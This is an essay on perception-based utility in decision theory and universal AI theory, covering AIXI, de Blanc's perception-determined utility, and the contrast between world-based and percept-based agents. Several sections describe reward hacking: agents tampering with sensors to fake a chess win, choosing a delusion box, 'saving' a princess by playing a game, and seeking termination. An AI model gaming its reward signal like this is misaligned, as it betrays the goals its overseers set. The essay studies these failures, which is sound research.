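# Perception-based utility models: a description of human decisions or a mathematical simplification?

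## Background: an agent that values only what it perceives

A perception-based utility model is a mathematical model of decision-making in which an agent ranks possible futures solely by what it would perceive in them. The agent's utility function gives each possible future a number, higher for better, based only on the sequence of perceptions the agent receives. Two futures with the same perceptions therefore get the same number, however else they differ. This assumption is used in the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which studies ideal agents able to learn and act well in any environment a computer program could produce. People disagree about whether the assumption describes how anyone decides, sets a standard for deciding well, or merely makes the mathematics manageable.

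### The agent and its environment

These models divide time into steps. At each step the agent performs an action and the environment returns a percept, which is everything the agent receives at that step. A percept might be a camera image, a sentence, or a number on a dial. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score, the percept includes that score, called the reward. The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts.

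A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, including those that never occur. Similarly, a complete plan for a chess game would include a reply to every move the opponent might make. The environment is also a rule, which takes the history so far and the agent's latest action and determines either the next percept or the probability of each possible percept.

The agent knows its own policy but not its environment, so the theorist gives it a prior, which assigns a probability to each of a range of possible environments before the first percept arrives. After each percept, the agent updates these probabilities, ruling out environments that could not have produced the percept and giving more probability to those that made it likely. To judge a policy, the agent averages the utilities of the policy's possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. This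 average is the policy's expected utility, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example simple enough to work out by hand. An agent can choose between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2. The agent's percepts consist only of these rewards. Each time the agent takes action 2, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on.

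Always taking action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always takes action 2, the first reward arrives with probability 1/2 and contributes 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. The second arrives only if the interaction continues twice, so it contributes 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8. The next contributes 1/32, and the whole series sums to 2/3, so the cautious policy of always taking action 1 has the higher value.

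That agent knows which environment it is in. Suppose instead that it doesn't know whether action 2 is perilous, as above, or safe, in which case the bold policy of always taking it is worth 2. If the prior gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, the bold policy is worth the average of 2/3 and 2, or 4/3, and now beats the cautious one. If the prior puts the probability of peril at 9/10, the bold policy is worth only 0.8 and loses. The two policies are equal when that probability is 3/4. The agent should also update its probabilities from experience. If it starts at even odds, takes action 2 once and gets the reward, it should lower the probability of peril from 1/2 to 1/3, because the reward was certain in the safe environment and had only an even chance in the perilous one.

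These sums contain only rewards and probabilities, so the ranking of the two policies would be the same whether the rewards came from a grateful patient or from a broken vending machine.

### De Blanc's utility function and his caveat

A utility function over percepts need not involve rewards. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) allows any rule that assigns numbers to sequences of percepts. Y is the set of possible actions and X is the set of possible percepts. Both are sets of natural numbers, so a percept is a code with no meaning attached. An environment Q takes the string of actions so far and returns a percept. Each Q always returns the same percept for a given string of actions, so the only uncertainty in the model is which Q the agent faces.

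The prior must give positive probability to every environment that a computer program could implement, and it must be possible to compute a lower limit on each probability from the program's description. For example, De Blanc numbers all programs, gives program number i the weight 2^(−i), and rescales the weights of the programs that define proper environments so that they add up to 1.

Then comes the utility function:

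U : X^ℕ → ℝ

Here X^ℕ is the set of all infinite sequences of percepts and ℝ is the set of real numbers. The agent's actions are not an input. They affect utility only through the percepts that they bring about. After n steps, with actions y₁ … yₙ behind it and percepts x₁ … xₙ received, the agent judges a policy by the quantity

E( U(x₁ … xₙ xₙ₊₁ xₙ₊₂ …) | Q answers y₁ … yₙ with x₁ … xₙ )

For each environment that fits the record so far, one appends the percepts that the policy would produce there to those already received, then applies U to the whole sequence. The policy's expected utility is the average of the results over these environments.

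No calculation that stops can read an infinite sequence, so de Blanc's definition of a computable utility function uses bounds. A program reads the percepts received up to some point and returns a lower and an upper bound on the utility of the whole sequence. The two bounds converge on the true value as the program reads further. For example, if every reward lies between 0 and 1 and is discounted by weights that halve at each step, as above, then the rewards after the tenth step can add at most 1/1024 to the total.

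De Blanc needed this setup for a theorem about unbounded utility functions, which can leave an agent with no defined expected utilities to compare. In his abstract he refers to "some plausible assumptions (and maybe one not-so-plausible assumption)", and by the last he presumably means the domain of U. In the body of the paper he calls this domain perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption he makes, and compares it to assuming that a person cares about his or her perception of family and friends, and not about the family and friends.

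He was blunter in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong from about the same time. He defined a perception-determined utility function, his name for a perception-based one, as a function determined only by the signals that a mind receives from the world. His example is pleasure minus pain, and his counterexample is the number of living humans. He argued that decision theory leaves people free to care about either. So he did not believe that the utility function in his theorem was the only kind a rational agent could have, which is relevant to how we read his caveat.

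### AIXI, the best-known case

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, the agent that made this style of theory famous, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI maximises its expected reward, which Hutter called credit, without knowing the true environment.

In the definition that Wyeth and Hutter use, each percept has two parts, an observation and a reward. The utility of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards,

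γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the weights γₜ have a finite sum. The prior covers an enormous class of environments and favours simple ones: an environment ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore starts with about a thousand times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. AIXI is the agent whose policy maximises expected utility under this prior.

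Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu give a plainer account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, where AIXI resembles an idealised scientist. It treats its surroundings as a program that it cannot inspect, keeps the candidate programs that fit the history so far, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. To choose an action, it takes each percept that might come next, adds the reward at that step to the reward it can expect from then on, and multiplies the sum by the percept's probability. Their version adds up rewards over a fixed lifetime without discounting. They stress that AIXI is a formal model, far from a practical design, because no computer program can calculate the optimal action in general.

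They use "percept" for the observation alone, whereas Wyeth and Hutter count the reward as part of the percept. In Wyeth and Hutter's usage, AIXI's utility is a function of its percepts alone, because the utility is a sum of rewards and the rewards are part of the percepts. Wei Dai could therefore cite AIXI as his example of an agent with a perception-determined utility function when he listed ways to design a selfish agent in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011).

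AIXI is a narrow case of what de Blanc allowed. Its discounted sum scores each percept separately and adds up the scores, whereas de Blanc's U could also depend on the order in which percepts arrive, or on whether a certain percept ever arrives. AIXI also doesn't determine which percepts are good, since the score arrives from outside with the observation. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as a limitation and extend AIXI to utility functions that take the whole history as input, including actions. They remark in a footnote that a wider class of utility functions is perhaps preferable for modelling human cognition too, which is at least a hint that Hutter does not regard reward maximisation as a description of human beings.

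### Why theorists chose this form

One reason to define utility over percepts is that an agent has access to nothing else. A commenter under de Blanc's post argued that if an agent's knowledge of its own internal state counts as the output of internal sensors, then all it has access to is sense data. To evaluate the state of the world, the agent would first have to reconstruct that state from its percepts, so any world-based utility function it can actually calculate is a perception-based function with an extra step. De Blanc's post rejects a similar argument. He grants that the agent must calculate inside its own mind, but says it can use a forecast of the world and need not use a forecast of its own later experience. How much of the commenter's argument survives that reply is a question about ideal agents, but limited access is still a reasonable ground for writing down a perception-based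 model.

Defining utility over percepts is also convenient for a theory that aims to cover every computable environment, because the theorist does not have to specify what each environment contains. If utility depended on the number of living humans, someone would have to define a living human in every environment to which the prior gives weight. For AIXI, those environments are programs of every kind, most of which contain nothing that resembles a person. But they all take in actions and put out percepts, so a utility function over percepts makes sense in every one. A commenter on Wei Dai's post made the related point that AIXI works with programs and sequences of observations, not with states of a world and their properties.

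Finally, the assumption helps with proofs. If utility depends only on percepts, a theorist who wants an environment with a certain utility can pick a sequence of percepts that has that utility and write a program that emits it, without having to show that the program also contains friends, families or paperclips.

Another commenter under de Blanc's post offered that defence. The people the commenter had seen using perception-determined utility in AI or philosophy "weren't confused", the comment said; they had made the assumption in order to prove theorems. Hutter's work was one of the examples. The commenter also mentioned an exception, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber had proved theorems without the assumption, so it helps theorists but is not necessary for their work.

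Two years later, the same commenter returned to the thread with a new paper by Daniel Dewey, whom de Blanc had advised. The paper used perception-determined utility but contained no theorems, and the commenter wondered whether Dewey, and now de Blanc, really thought such functions were a good idea. The reply was that they do not describe human values well. I doubt that a short forum exchange settles what a whole field had in mind, but it does show that the desire to prove theorems was already an incomplete explanation for using these functions in 2011.

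### Two claims in one model

The model rests on two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The domain claim is that utility depends only on percepts. The maximisation claim is that the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

Neither claim implies the other. An agent that maximises the expected number of living humans satisfies the maximisation claim but violates the domain claim. A person who cares only about his own comfort, and who settles for the first tolerable armchair instead of searching for the best one, satisfies the domain claim but violates the maximisation claim. Readers of de Blanc's post soon raised this issue. One objected that humans are not utility maximisers, so there was no need to argue about whether their utility is perception-determined. Another observed that expected utility maximisation seemed irrelevant to the post's main point. The second reader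 was right about the logic, since one can ask what an agent cares about without assuming that it maximises anything. Later sections test the two claims separately because evidence against one may not count against the other.

The maximisation claim assumes a best policy, which may not exist even in theory. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that gives a single, undiscounted reward when the agent first takes a certain action, equal to 1 − 1/t if that happens at step t. Acting at step 10 yields 0.9 and acting at step 100 yields 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that always waits receives nothing. This agent therefore has no best policy, even though its utility depends only on its percepts, as the domain claim requires.

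## How utility over perceptions differs from utility over the world

De Blanc wrote *The Domain of Your Utility Function* mainly to refute the argument that nobody can care about anything except experiences. If that argument worked, a utility function over percepts would be the only kind a mind could have.

### The argument that one can only care about experiences

Premise by premise, the argument runs as follows.

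1. A person's choice depends on the world only through the state of her mind. A mother who believes that her son is safe will act in the same way whether or not he is. Her mind *screens off* the world from her choice: once we know everything about her mind, learning more about the world tells us nothing more about what she will choose.
2. Utility guides choice, so the input to her utility function must be a state of mind and not a state of the world.
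3. The outcomes that she compares lie in the future, and the states of mind in those outcomes are the experiences that she would have there.
4. She can therefore judge only between anticipated experiences, never between external consequences.

Someone who accepts this has an answer to every apparent counterexample. If a woman says she would die to save other people, they can reply that she must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life. De Blanc thought this psychologically unrealistic. He suspected that a brain cannot register so much joy in so short a time, though he admitted he had no good reference for it.

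His main reply is that "state of mind" means the mind that is choosing now in premise 2, but the mind that will exist later in premise 3. De Blanc drew the present mind as a big box full of imagined futures, each containing a tiny box for the mind the person would have in that future. A perception-based calculation uses only the contents of the tiny boxes. But the big box also holds the rest of each imagined future, so a calculation can just as well count how many people are alive there, or how many of them have ice cream cones. A father who buys life insurance makes this kind of calculation, since he will have no experiences once the policy pays out.

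So the calculation happens in the present mind, as premise 1 requires, but may still concern something the person will never learn of. De Blanc added that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which a person's preferences amount to maximising expected utility.

This reply refutes the argument that utility *must* depend on experiences, but it doesn't show that a utility function over experiences is incoherent. One reader objected that an agent could count only the paperclips in its field of vision, which is true, and de Blanc didn't need to deny it. Another reader tried to repair the argument by suggesting that the woman may now enjoy thinking of herself as someone who would die for others, and that when the day comes she would find losing that self-image worse than dying. That may be true of some people, but it is a hypothesis about their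 motives, and the original argument was supposed to show that no other motive was possible.

A programmer can make the mistake in premise 3 when designing an agent. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) describes an agent with a function, CalculateUtility, that computes how good the state of the universe is according to the agent's current knowledge. Option A would leave the agent believing that the universe is in a state worth 10 when the true state is worth 0, and option B would achieve a state worth 6. If the agent picks the action after which it expects CalculateUtility to return the highest number, it picks A. If it applies CalculateUtility now to the states it predicts each action would bring about, it gets 0 for A and 6 for B, so it picks B. Both designs contain the same utility function, which takes states of the universe as its input.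 A programmer can therefore write a world-based utility function and still build an agent that acts on its perceptions, by having it maximise the output of a later calculation.

### The two pills

A commenter on de Blanc's post described a case in which the two kinds of utility rank two choices in opposite order. Your best friend is dying, and you have two pills. If he swallows pill A, he recovers but gives off a pheromone that permanently convinces you he died, and you never meet him again. If you swallow pill B, he dies, but you always believe that he recovered and moved to another planet, and you occasionally hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him. You cannot use both pills. Suppose a living friend is worth 10 and a dead one 0.

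| | What happens | What you perceive | World-based utility | Perception-based utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A | He lives | He seems dead | 10 | 0 |
| Pill B | He dies | He seems alive | 0 | 10 |

The two rankings are opposite, and they remain so when the cure is uncertain. Suppose that pill A cures only one patient in five but convinces you that the patient has died whether or not it works. Its world-based value falls to 2, which is still more than 0. Its perception-based value stays at 0, and would be 0 even if the pill never worked, because the cure rate doesn't affect what you perceive.

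The commenter expected readers to choose pill A and concluded that people do not "(only)" want a state of mind. The "only" is needed because someone who picks pill A could still care a good deal about appearances. If you give the fact a weight of k and the appearance a weight of 1 − k, pill A is worth 10k and pill B is worth 10(1 − k), so you will choose A whenever k is above one half. Another reader objected that a hallucination you couldn't distinguish from your friend would be as sentient as he is. If so, pill B would not simply mean losing a life, but the two utility functions would still differ in the same way.

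Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version of the same contrast. An agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s with probability B(s | a). A principal, the person or program in charge of the agent, observes the state and sends a reward equal to its true utility. On the way to the agent, the reward passes through a function that depends on the state and may distort it, so the agent receives reward r with probability B(r | s). A reward agent picks the action that maximises

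Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

while a utility agent picks the action that maximises

Σₛ B(s | a) · u(s)

The second sum does not include the received reward. The pills fit this form if the principal sends 10 when the friend lives and 0 when he dies, pill A turns every reward into 0, and pill B turns every reward into 10. The two sums then reproduce the last two columns of the table. Everitt and Hutter use the example of a chess player that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A sufficiently intelligent reward agent would make its sensors report a win, but a utility agent would have to reach a winning position on the board.

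A drawback of the utility agent is that somebody must write down u. Everitt and Hutter note that this is hard for a vague goal such as making people happy. It is harder still when the designers cannot interpret the agent's internal representation of the world, as with a neural network. The designers of a reward agent only have to reward results they like.

The two kinds of utility can also coincide. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a forum post that classifies agents by the inputs to their utility functions, points out that in many toy examples each state of the environment produces a different observation. This is true of a board-game program that sees the whole board and cannot tamper with its view, so for any utility function over positions, there is one over observations that gives the same values. The two kinds of utility can rank outcomes in opposite orders only when different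 states can produce the same observation.

### Whether a usable world-based utility is already perception-based

A commenter on de Blanc's post made the converse argument that, because agents have access only to sense data, any world-based utility function an agent can calculate is already perception-based. The diagram of boxes does not refute this argument. Neither does de Blanc's reply, because the commenter can accept that the calculation is about the world and still maintain that its result depends only on data. The mathematics largely supports the commenter, provided that the data include the agent's own actions.

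Let w be the whole course of the world and u(w) its utility. Let h be a complete history, with every action that the agent takes and every percept that it receives. Define a history-based utility function by

U(h) = E[u(w) | h] = Σ_w P(w | h) · u(w)

U gives each history the average utility of the worlds in which it could have occurred, weighted by their probabilities given that history. Now take any policy π, and let P_π(h) be the probability that it leads to history h. The policy's expected utility according to U is

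Σ_h P_π(h) · U(h) = Σ_h P_π(h) · Σ_w P(w | h) · u(w) = Σ_w P_π(w) · u(w)

and the last expression is the policy's expected utility according to u. The final step is the law of total expectation, by which an average of group averages, weighted by the size of each group, equals the overall average. One can find the average height in a school by averaging the class averages in this way. Since the two expected utilities are equal for every policy, U and u rank all policies identically.

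The derivation relies on P(w | h) being the same for every policy. Otherwise U would change with the policy and could not serve as a common scale. It stays the same because h contains the actions. The probability of facing environment q and living through history h is

P(q) · P(percepts in h | actions in h, q) · π(h)

where π(h) is the probability that the policy chooses those actions when it receives those percepts. To find the probability of q given h, one divides this product by the sum of the same products over all environments. The factor π(h) appears in every one of them, so it cancels.

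Two contributors to LessWrong worked this out for AIXI. Alex Mennen (2012), in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, reasoned that the program running the world and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, and so proposed a utility function u(q, actions). In the comments Mennen and a user called Anja converted it into a function of the history:

U(h) = Σ u(q, actions) · 2^(−ℓ(q)) ÷ Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

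Both sums run over the programs q that would have produced the percepts in h in response to the actions in h, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Suppose only two programs fit, a 3-bit program in which your friend is alive and a 5-bit program in which he is dead. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so U(h) = (10 × 1/8) / (1/8 + 1/32) = 8. This is the conditional expectation again, with AIXI's preference for short programs as the prior.

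U assigns the right values in the pill example. It assigns 10 to the history in which you give your friend pill A and then hear that he has died, and 0 to the history in which you take pill B and then hear that he is well.

If we now remove the actions from the history, leaving only the bad or good news, a utility function can still rank the pills correctly by scoring the bad news 10 and the good news 0. But suppose there are two more options. If you do nothing, your friend dies and you hear the bad news. If you call a doctor, the doctor cures him and you hear the good news. Pill A and doing nothing now produce the same percepts, so any function of percepts alone must give them the same score, although pill A saves your friend and doing nothing lets him die. Taking the conditional expectation of u also fails, because its value given the bad news alone depends on your policy. It is 10 if your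 policy was to use pill A, 0 if it was to do nothing, and 5 if you tossed a coin between them.

The commenter's conclusion therefore holds for utility over histories but not for utility over percepts alone. It is also weaker than it sounds, because the history is part of the world, so every utility function over histories is also a utility function over the world.

The equivalence assumes a fixed prior. Suppose that you value a living friend at 10 and a dead one at 0, that pill A may be a dud, and that you will be convinced your friend is dead whether or not it works. The history of pill A followed by bad news has a U of 9 if you think the pill works with probability 0.9, but a U of 3 if you put the probability at 0.3. U therefore mixes your values with a belief, whereas de Blanc, like most decision theorists, specifies the utility function and the prior separately. If someone copied U from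 an agent with the 0.9 prior into one with the 0.3 prior, the second agent would still score pill A at 9.

It also assumes perfect memory. In de Blanc's model, the policy receives the full record of past actions and percepts at every step. The pills violate this assumption, because someone who remembered taking pill B and reasoned correctly could not remain convinced that her friend was alive. When she chooses, she can still evaluate the complete history, including the part she is about to forget. Afterwards she has only what she remembers, which is just the news if she forgets which option she took. The probability that her friend is alive then depends on her policy, exactly as it did when we removed the actions.

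Even with a fixed prior and perfect memory, the converted function can be harder to compute. Anja's follow-up post, *Save the princess: a tale of AIXI and utility*, states the equivalence as a lemma and then qualifies it. Suppose a program can approximate the world-based utilities from below, printing better and better lower bounds. Converting them requires dividing by the total weight of the programs that fit the history, which no program can compute. A program can still approximate the resulting function, but no longer from below. Anja therefore tentatively preferred the version that takes the environment as an input.

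A reader of that post raised a deeper difficulty. AIXI considers only computable environments, so if the real world is at least as complex as the agent, none of the agent's hypotheses contains the true state of the world. The agent therefore applies u only to approximations, selected because they predict its percepts, and a model that predicts percepts well may be wrong about whatever has utility. The equation between U and u still holds, but both sides are averages over the agent's hypotheses, and both can be wrong about the world.

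### Reward, percepts, history, model and world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed something between utility over the history and utility over the world. His motivating example was his dogs, which were out of sight. He was confident they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He judged them reasonably happy based on his mental model of the house, since he had no observation of the dogs at that moment.

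A model-based utility function, as Hibbard defines it, works in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from the history h of its actions and observations. Out of all candidate programs q, it picks the one with the highest value of P(h | q) · ρ(q), where ρ(q) is the prior probability of q and favours short programs. Call this program q₀. It has internal states, some of which the agent never observes, and z stands for one possible sequence of them. The agent then averages over these sequences:

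u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

Here u_q₀(h, z) is the utility of history h together with the hidden course of events z. If all that matters is whether your friend is alive, the sum reduces to 10 times the probability that he is alive plus 0 times the probability that he is dead.

This resembles the conditional expectation in the previous derivation, but Hibbard's agent uses one model, while the derivation averages over all of them. Suppose that, given the history, a program in which your friend is alive has probability 0.6 and a program in which he is dead has probability 0.4. The full average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, but Hibbard's formula uses only the more likely program and gives 10. Hibbard's agent can therefore overvalue a gamble on the friend's survival. The advantage is that the agent has only one model to search for what its designer cares about.

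The formula takes actions as well as observations because, as Hibbard explains, the agent could not otherwise allow for how its own behaviour stops it from observing the world. A robot that has covered its camera sees the same blackness as a robot at night, and it can tell which explanation is right only from the record of its actions. Hibbard used this to argue that his agents would not choose a delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent set its own percepts.

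The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned any model, so the designer must describe what matters and hope that something in the model will match. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If nothing in the learned model matches "John Smith", the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard accepts that his method cannot work in arbitrary environments, which is a real limitation for a theory meant to cover all computable ones. But he argues that defining utility over observations would not solve the problem. Although such a function has a value in every environment, a designer who knows nothing about the environment does not know which observations to reward.

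The table sets out the five possible inputs, from the narrowest to the widest.

| Input to utility | Formula | Example | Choice between the pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + … | AIXI | B, if the reward follows appearances |
| Percept sequence | U(x₁x₂x₃…) | de Blanc's agent | B, if a friend who seems alive scores higher |
| History | U(a₁e₁a₂e₂…), with actions a and percepts e | Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI | Either, depending on U |
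| Modelled state | Σ_z P(z ∣ h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z) | Hibbard's agent | A, if its model is right about the pills |
| World | u(w) | Everitt and Hutter's utility agent | A |

Wyeth and Hutter treat both Mennen's proposal and Hibbard's as special cases of their history-based agents, as the derivation suggests. But choosing U still takes the designer a good deal of work. Mennen objected that a history-based function still receives only what the agent can see. The designer can penalise actions that look like tampering with the percepts, but the agent will exploit any kind of tampering the designer leaves out. Anja gave the example of designers who assign high utility to histories in which a hero appears to save a damsel in distress. Their agent saves a princess by playing Super Mario. Some history-based function matches the designers' wishes, but to write it they must work out what every history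 implies about the world.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* adds two inputs missing from the table. An agent's utility may depend on its own internal states, as with an imagined "meditation bot" that wants only inner peace, or on its actions alone, as with a "twitch-bot" that wants only to twitch. Internal states matter here because the screening-off argument was about states of mind, while the formal models use percepts. The argument applies to those models only if the agent's awareness of its own mind counts as a percept.

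The domains also differ when the percepts stop. AIXI's hypotheses include environments that end the interaction after finitely many steps, and Wyeth and Hutter note that some theorists interpret this as the agent's death. The sum of rewards then stops changing, as if every later reward were 0. An agent whose rewards are all negative would therefore get a higher total by dying, and earlier work that Wyeth and Hutter cite found suicidal behaviour in such agents. In a history-based model, someone must decide what each unfinished history is worth. A world-based function already covers these cases because it depends on what happens in the world, including whether the friend goes on living after the agent's last percept.

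### The indifference test

To conclude that a perception-based agent prefers pill B, one must assume that it likes to perceive its friend alive. A more general test needs no assumption about which percepts it likes. If two acts lead to the same percepts with the same probabilities, a perception-based agent must be indifferent between them. The proof takes one line. The expected utility of an act is

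Σₓ P(x | act) · U(x)

where x runs over the possible percept sequences, and if P(x | act) is the same for both acts at every x, the two sums are equal whatever U is. A strict preference between the acts therefore rules out every perception-based utility function at once. The test doesn't depend on the maximisation claim either. An agent that settles for any act with a good enough distribution of percepts must also treat the two acts alike.

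A simple test for an artificial agent is to offer it two buttons that show the same screen and give the same reward, one of which also cures a stranger it will never hear about again. The agent may know which button cures the stranger. In de Blanc's model it also remembers which one it pressed, because past actions are inputs to the policy, but they are not inputs to U. If the agent would give up even a little reward to press the button that cures the stranger, its utility function is not perception-based.

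People are harder to test because they perceive their own acts. Someone who presses the button that cures the stranger knows that she has done so and may feel pleased, while someone who presses the other may feel guilty. The two acts then lead to different percepts, so a preference between them doesn't show that she cares about anything beyond her percepts. A commenter on de Blanc's post tried to avoid this problem by asking whether you would kill someone for $100 if you could then have the memory erased and would never find out. Without the erasure, a perception-based utility function could explain a refusal by years of guilt, but with it, the killer's later percepts are those of an innocent person with an extra $100. Other readers replied that they wouldn't trust the offer, or that people might lie about their answer. The commenter then changed the question to ask what you would do, not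 what you would say, and suggested adding that there would be no other consequences for you.

Even in the amended question, some minutes pass between the killing and the erasure. A utility function over the whole sequence of percepts counts those minutes and could give them an enormous negative value. De Blanc doubts that a person could feel a lifetime of satisfaction in a few moments, and the same doubt applies equally to a lifetime of horror. But that doubt is about human brains, and the mathematics allows any utility function.

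Shortening those minutes doesn't remove the problem. As long as a person perceives which act she is performing, her percepts record her actions, so a function of her percepts can do whatever a function of her history can do. By the conditional-expectation result, it can reproduce any world-based preference, including a preference for pill A. A defender who counts awareness of one's own acts as a percept can therefore accommodate every possible choice, but only because the domain claim no longer excludes any. To make a testable claim about people, the defender must also say which percepts matter and by how much, for example that utility is pleasure minus pain.

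## What a decision model can claim: description, norm or simplification

To test a perception-based model, we need to know whether it is meant to describe how people choose, to say how they ought to choose, or only to simplify the mathematics. Suppose a model assumes that people care only about pleasure and pain. Evidence that they care about other things would count against it as a description, but much less as a norm. A mathematician who made the assumption only to finish a proof may have already known it was false.

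A commuter, Ruth, can drive to work by two routes. The motorway takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 50 when there is a jam. The back road always takes 30. In a simple model of Ruth, her utility is minus the minutes she spends in the car, and she picks the route with the higher expected utility. If the probability of a jam is p, the motorway takes 20 + 30p minutes on average, so she takes it when p is below 1/3. On dry days p is 1/4, and the motorway averages 27.5 minutes. On wet days p is 1/2, and it averages 35. The model is perception-based because her utility depends only on something she perceives, which is how long she spends in the car.

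Someone who puts this model forward could be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it means for Ruth | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | She weighs the minutes by their probabilities and picks the lower average | Choices that don't fit, or signs that she decides in another way |
| As-if | She chooses as she would if she did that sum | Choices that don't fit |
| Normative | She makes a mistake if she chooses otherwise | A good reason to choose otherwise |
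| Tractable simplification | Pretending that she is like this gives the right answer to some further question | A different answer once we drop the pretence |

### Description and as-if prediction

On the descriptive interpretation, decision theory is a kind of psychology that predicts and explains behaviour by the structure of people's beliefs and desires (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011). Expected utility theory would then require people to do a lot of mental work. *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* (Moscati, 2023) lists the steps a real person would have to follow in Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century version. Ruth would have to find the utility of each possible outcome of a route, multiply each utility by its probability, add up the products, do the same for the other route, and choose the route with the higher total.

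Suppose that Ruth has never done this calculation and simply takes the back road when it rains and the motorway when it doesn't. If her choices match the model's every day of the year, the as-if claim is true even though the descriptive claim is false. Moscati traces the as-if reading of expected utility to a 1948 article by the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage. They interpreted the theory as a claim that people behave as if they calculated expected utilities in a certain class of decisions, not that they consciously do so. On that reading, it would be no objection to the theory if psychologists found no sign that Ruth does the calculation.

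But the rule and the sum can lead to different choices when conditions change. Suppose the council improves the drainage on the motorway, so that jams happen on only one wet day in ten. The motorway now averages 23 minutes in the rain. A driver who did the sum would switch as soon as she learned the new figure, while Ruth would keep to the back road until something made her revise her rule. Even someone who only wants to predict the effect of the new drainage therefore needs to know how Ruth decides. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, cite the economist Peter Wakker for a similar view. Wakker accepts as-if models for a limited range of phenomena fixed in advance, but thinks that models whose parts match real psychological processes are better suited to unforeseen cases.

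Perhaps few models meet that higher standard. Behavioural economists often say theirs do, but Moscati disagrees. In cumulative prospect theory, the leading behavioural model of risky choice, Ruth would compare each journey time with a reference point, replace the probabilities with distorted weights, then multiply and add as before. Moscati argues that people could not carry out such procedures, consciously or unconsciously, and that these models are as-if models too, though he does not consider that a flaw.

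Expected utility theory also does not require people to calculate expected utilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which act to choose but leaves open how the agent arrives at it. Calculation takes time, and if Ruth needs five minutes to work out the best route, she spends 32.5 minutes on average on a dry day, which is worse than taking the slower route without thinking. A habit or a rule can be an efficient way to maximise expected utility, so finding that Ruth relies on one is not evidence against the as-if claim.

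But a person may also overlook an option, like the textbook's walker who follows the highway because it doesn't occur to her to take a nicer path through the park. If Ruth has forgotten a third road that takes 25 minutes in any weather, her choices no longer fit the model, so both the descriptive and the as-if claims are false of her.

### Norms and advice

Ruth's mistake doesn't make the normative claim false, because a norm exists partly to identify such mistakes. Refuting it requires a case in which she would be right to choose differently. Suppose she is driving to the airport one dry morning and will miss her flight if the journey takes more than 40 minutes. The motorway has the lower average journey time but gives her one chance in four of missing the flight, so she should take the back road.

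This refutes the claim that Ruth ought always to minimise her average time in the car, but not the claim that she ought to maximise expected utility. If catching the flight has utility 1 and missing it has utility 0, the back road has an expected utility of 1 and the motorway 3/4. A counterexample to a normative model may show only that the modeller put the wrong thing into the utility function, and the dispute over perception-based models is about what belongs in that function.

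Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, illustrate the difference between norm and description with transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They note that a person who consults three experts and follows the majority can easily violate it. Ruth could also violate it without experts if she compared three roads on speed, cost and scenery and, in each pair, preferred the road that was better on two of the three.

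| | Speed | Cost | Scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Back road | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Coast road | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose a driver prefers the motorway to the back road, the back road to the coast road, and the coast road to the motorway. Most normative models forbid such circular preferences. People sometimes have them, but that is a fact about people and doesn't show that the norm is wrong. Bell and colleagues still think it worth finding out whether those people want to get rid of them.

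They add a third use of decision theory, which they call prescriptive: helping real people to choose better. An adviser might help someone who cannot decide between A and C by finding a B that she clearly ranks between them, and then appealing to transitivity. But if Ruth's adviser used the back road as the middle option, he would persuade her that she prefers the motorway to the coast road, which is the reverse of what she says when asked directly. Bell and colleagues see this danger and recommend trying the same method in the opposite direction. A prescriptive model should be judged by whether it helps people, and it can fail to help even if its axioms are sound.

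Some apparent norms in a decision model may be there only for convenience. Ruth's model assumes that she has an exact probability for a jam, but she may only be able to say that a jam is fairly likely. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many so-called norms of rationality are idealisations that make the theorist's work easier, like the assumption in fluid mechanics that fluids are incompressible. If Colyvan is right about exact probabilities, Ruth is not irrational for lacking one, and the modeller must explain why the false precision does no harm.

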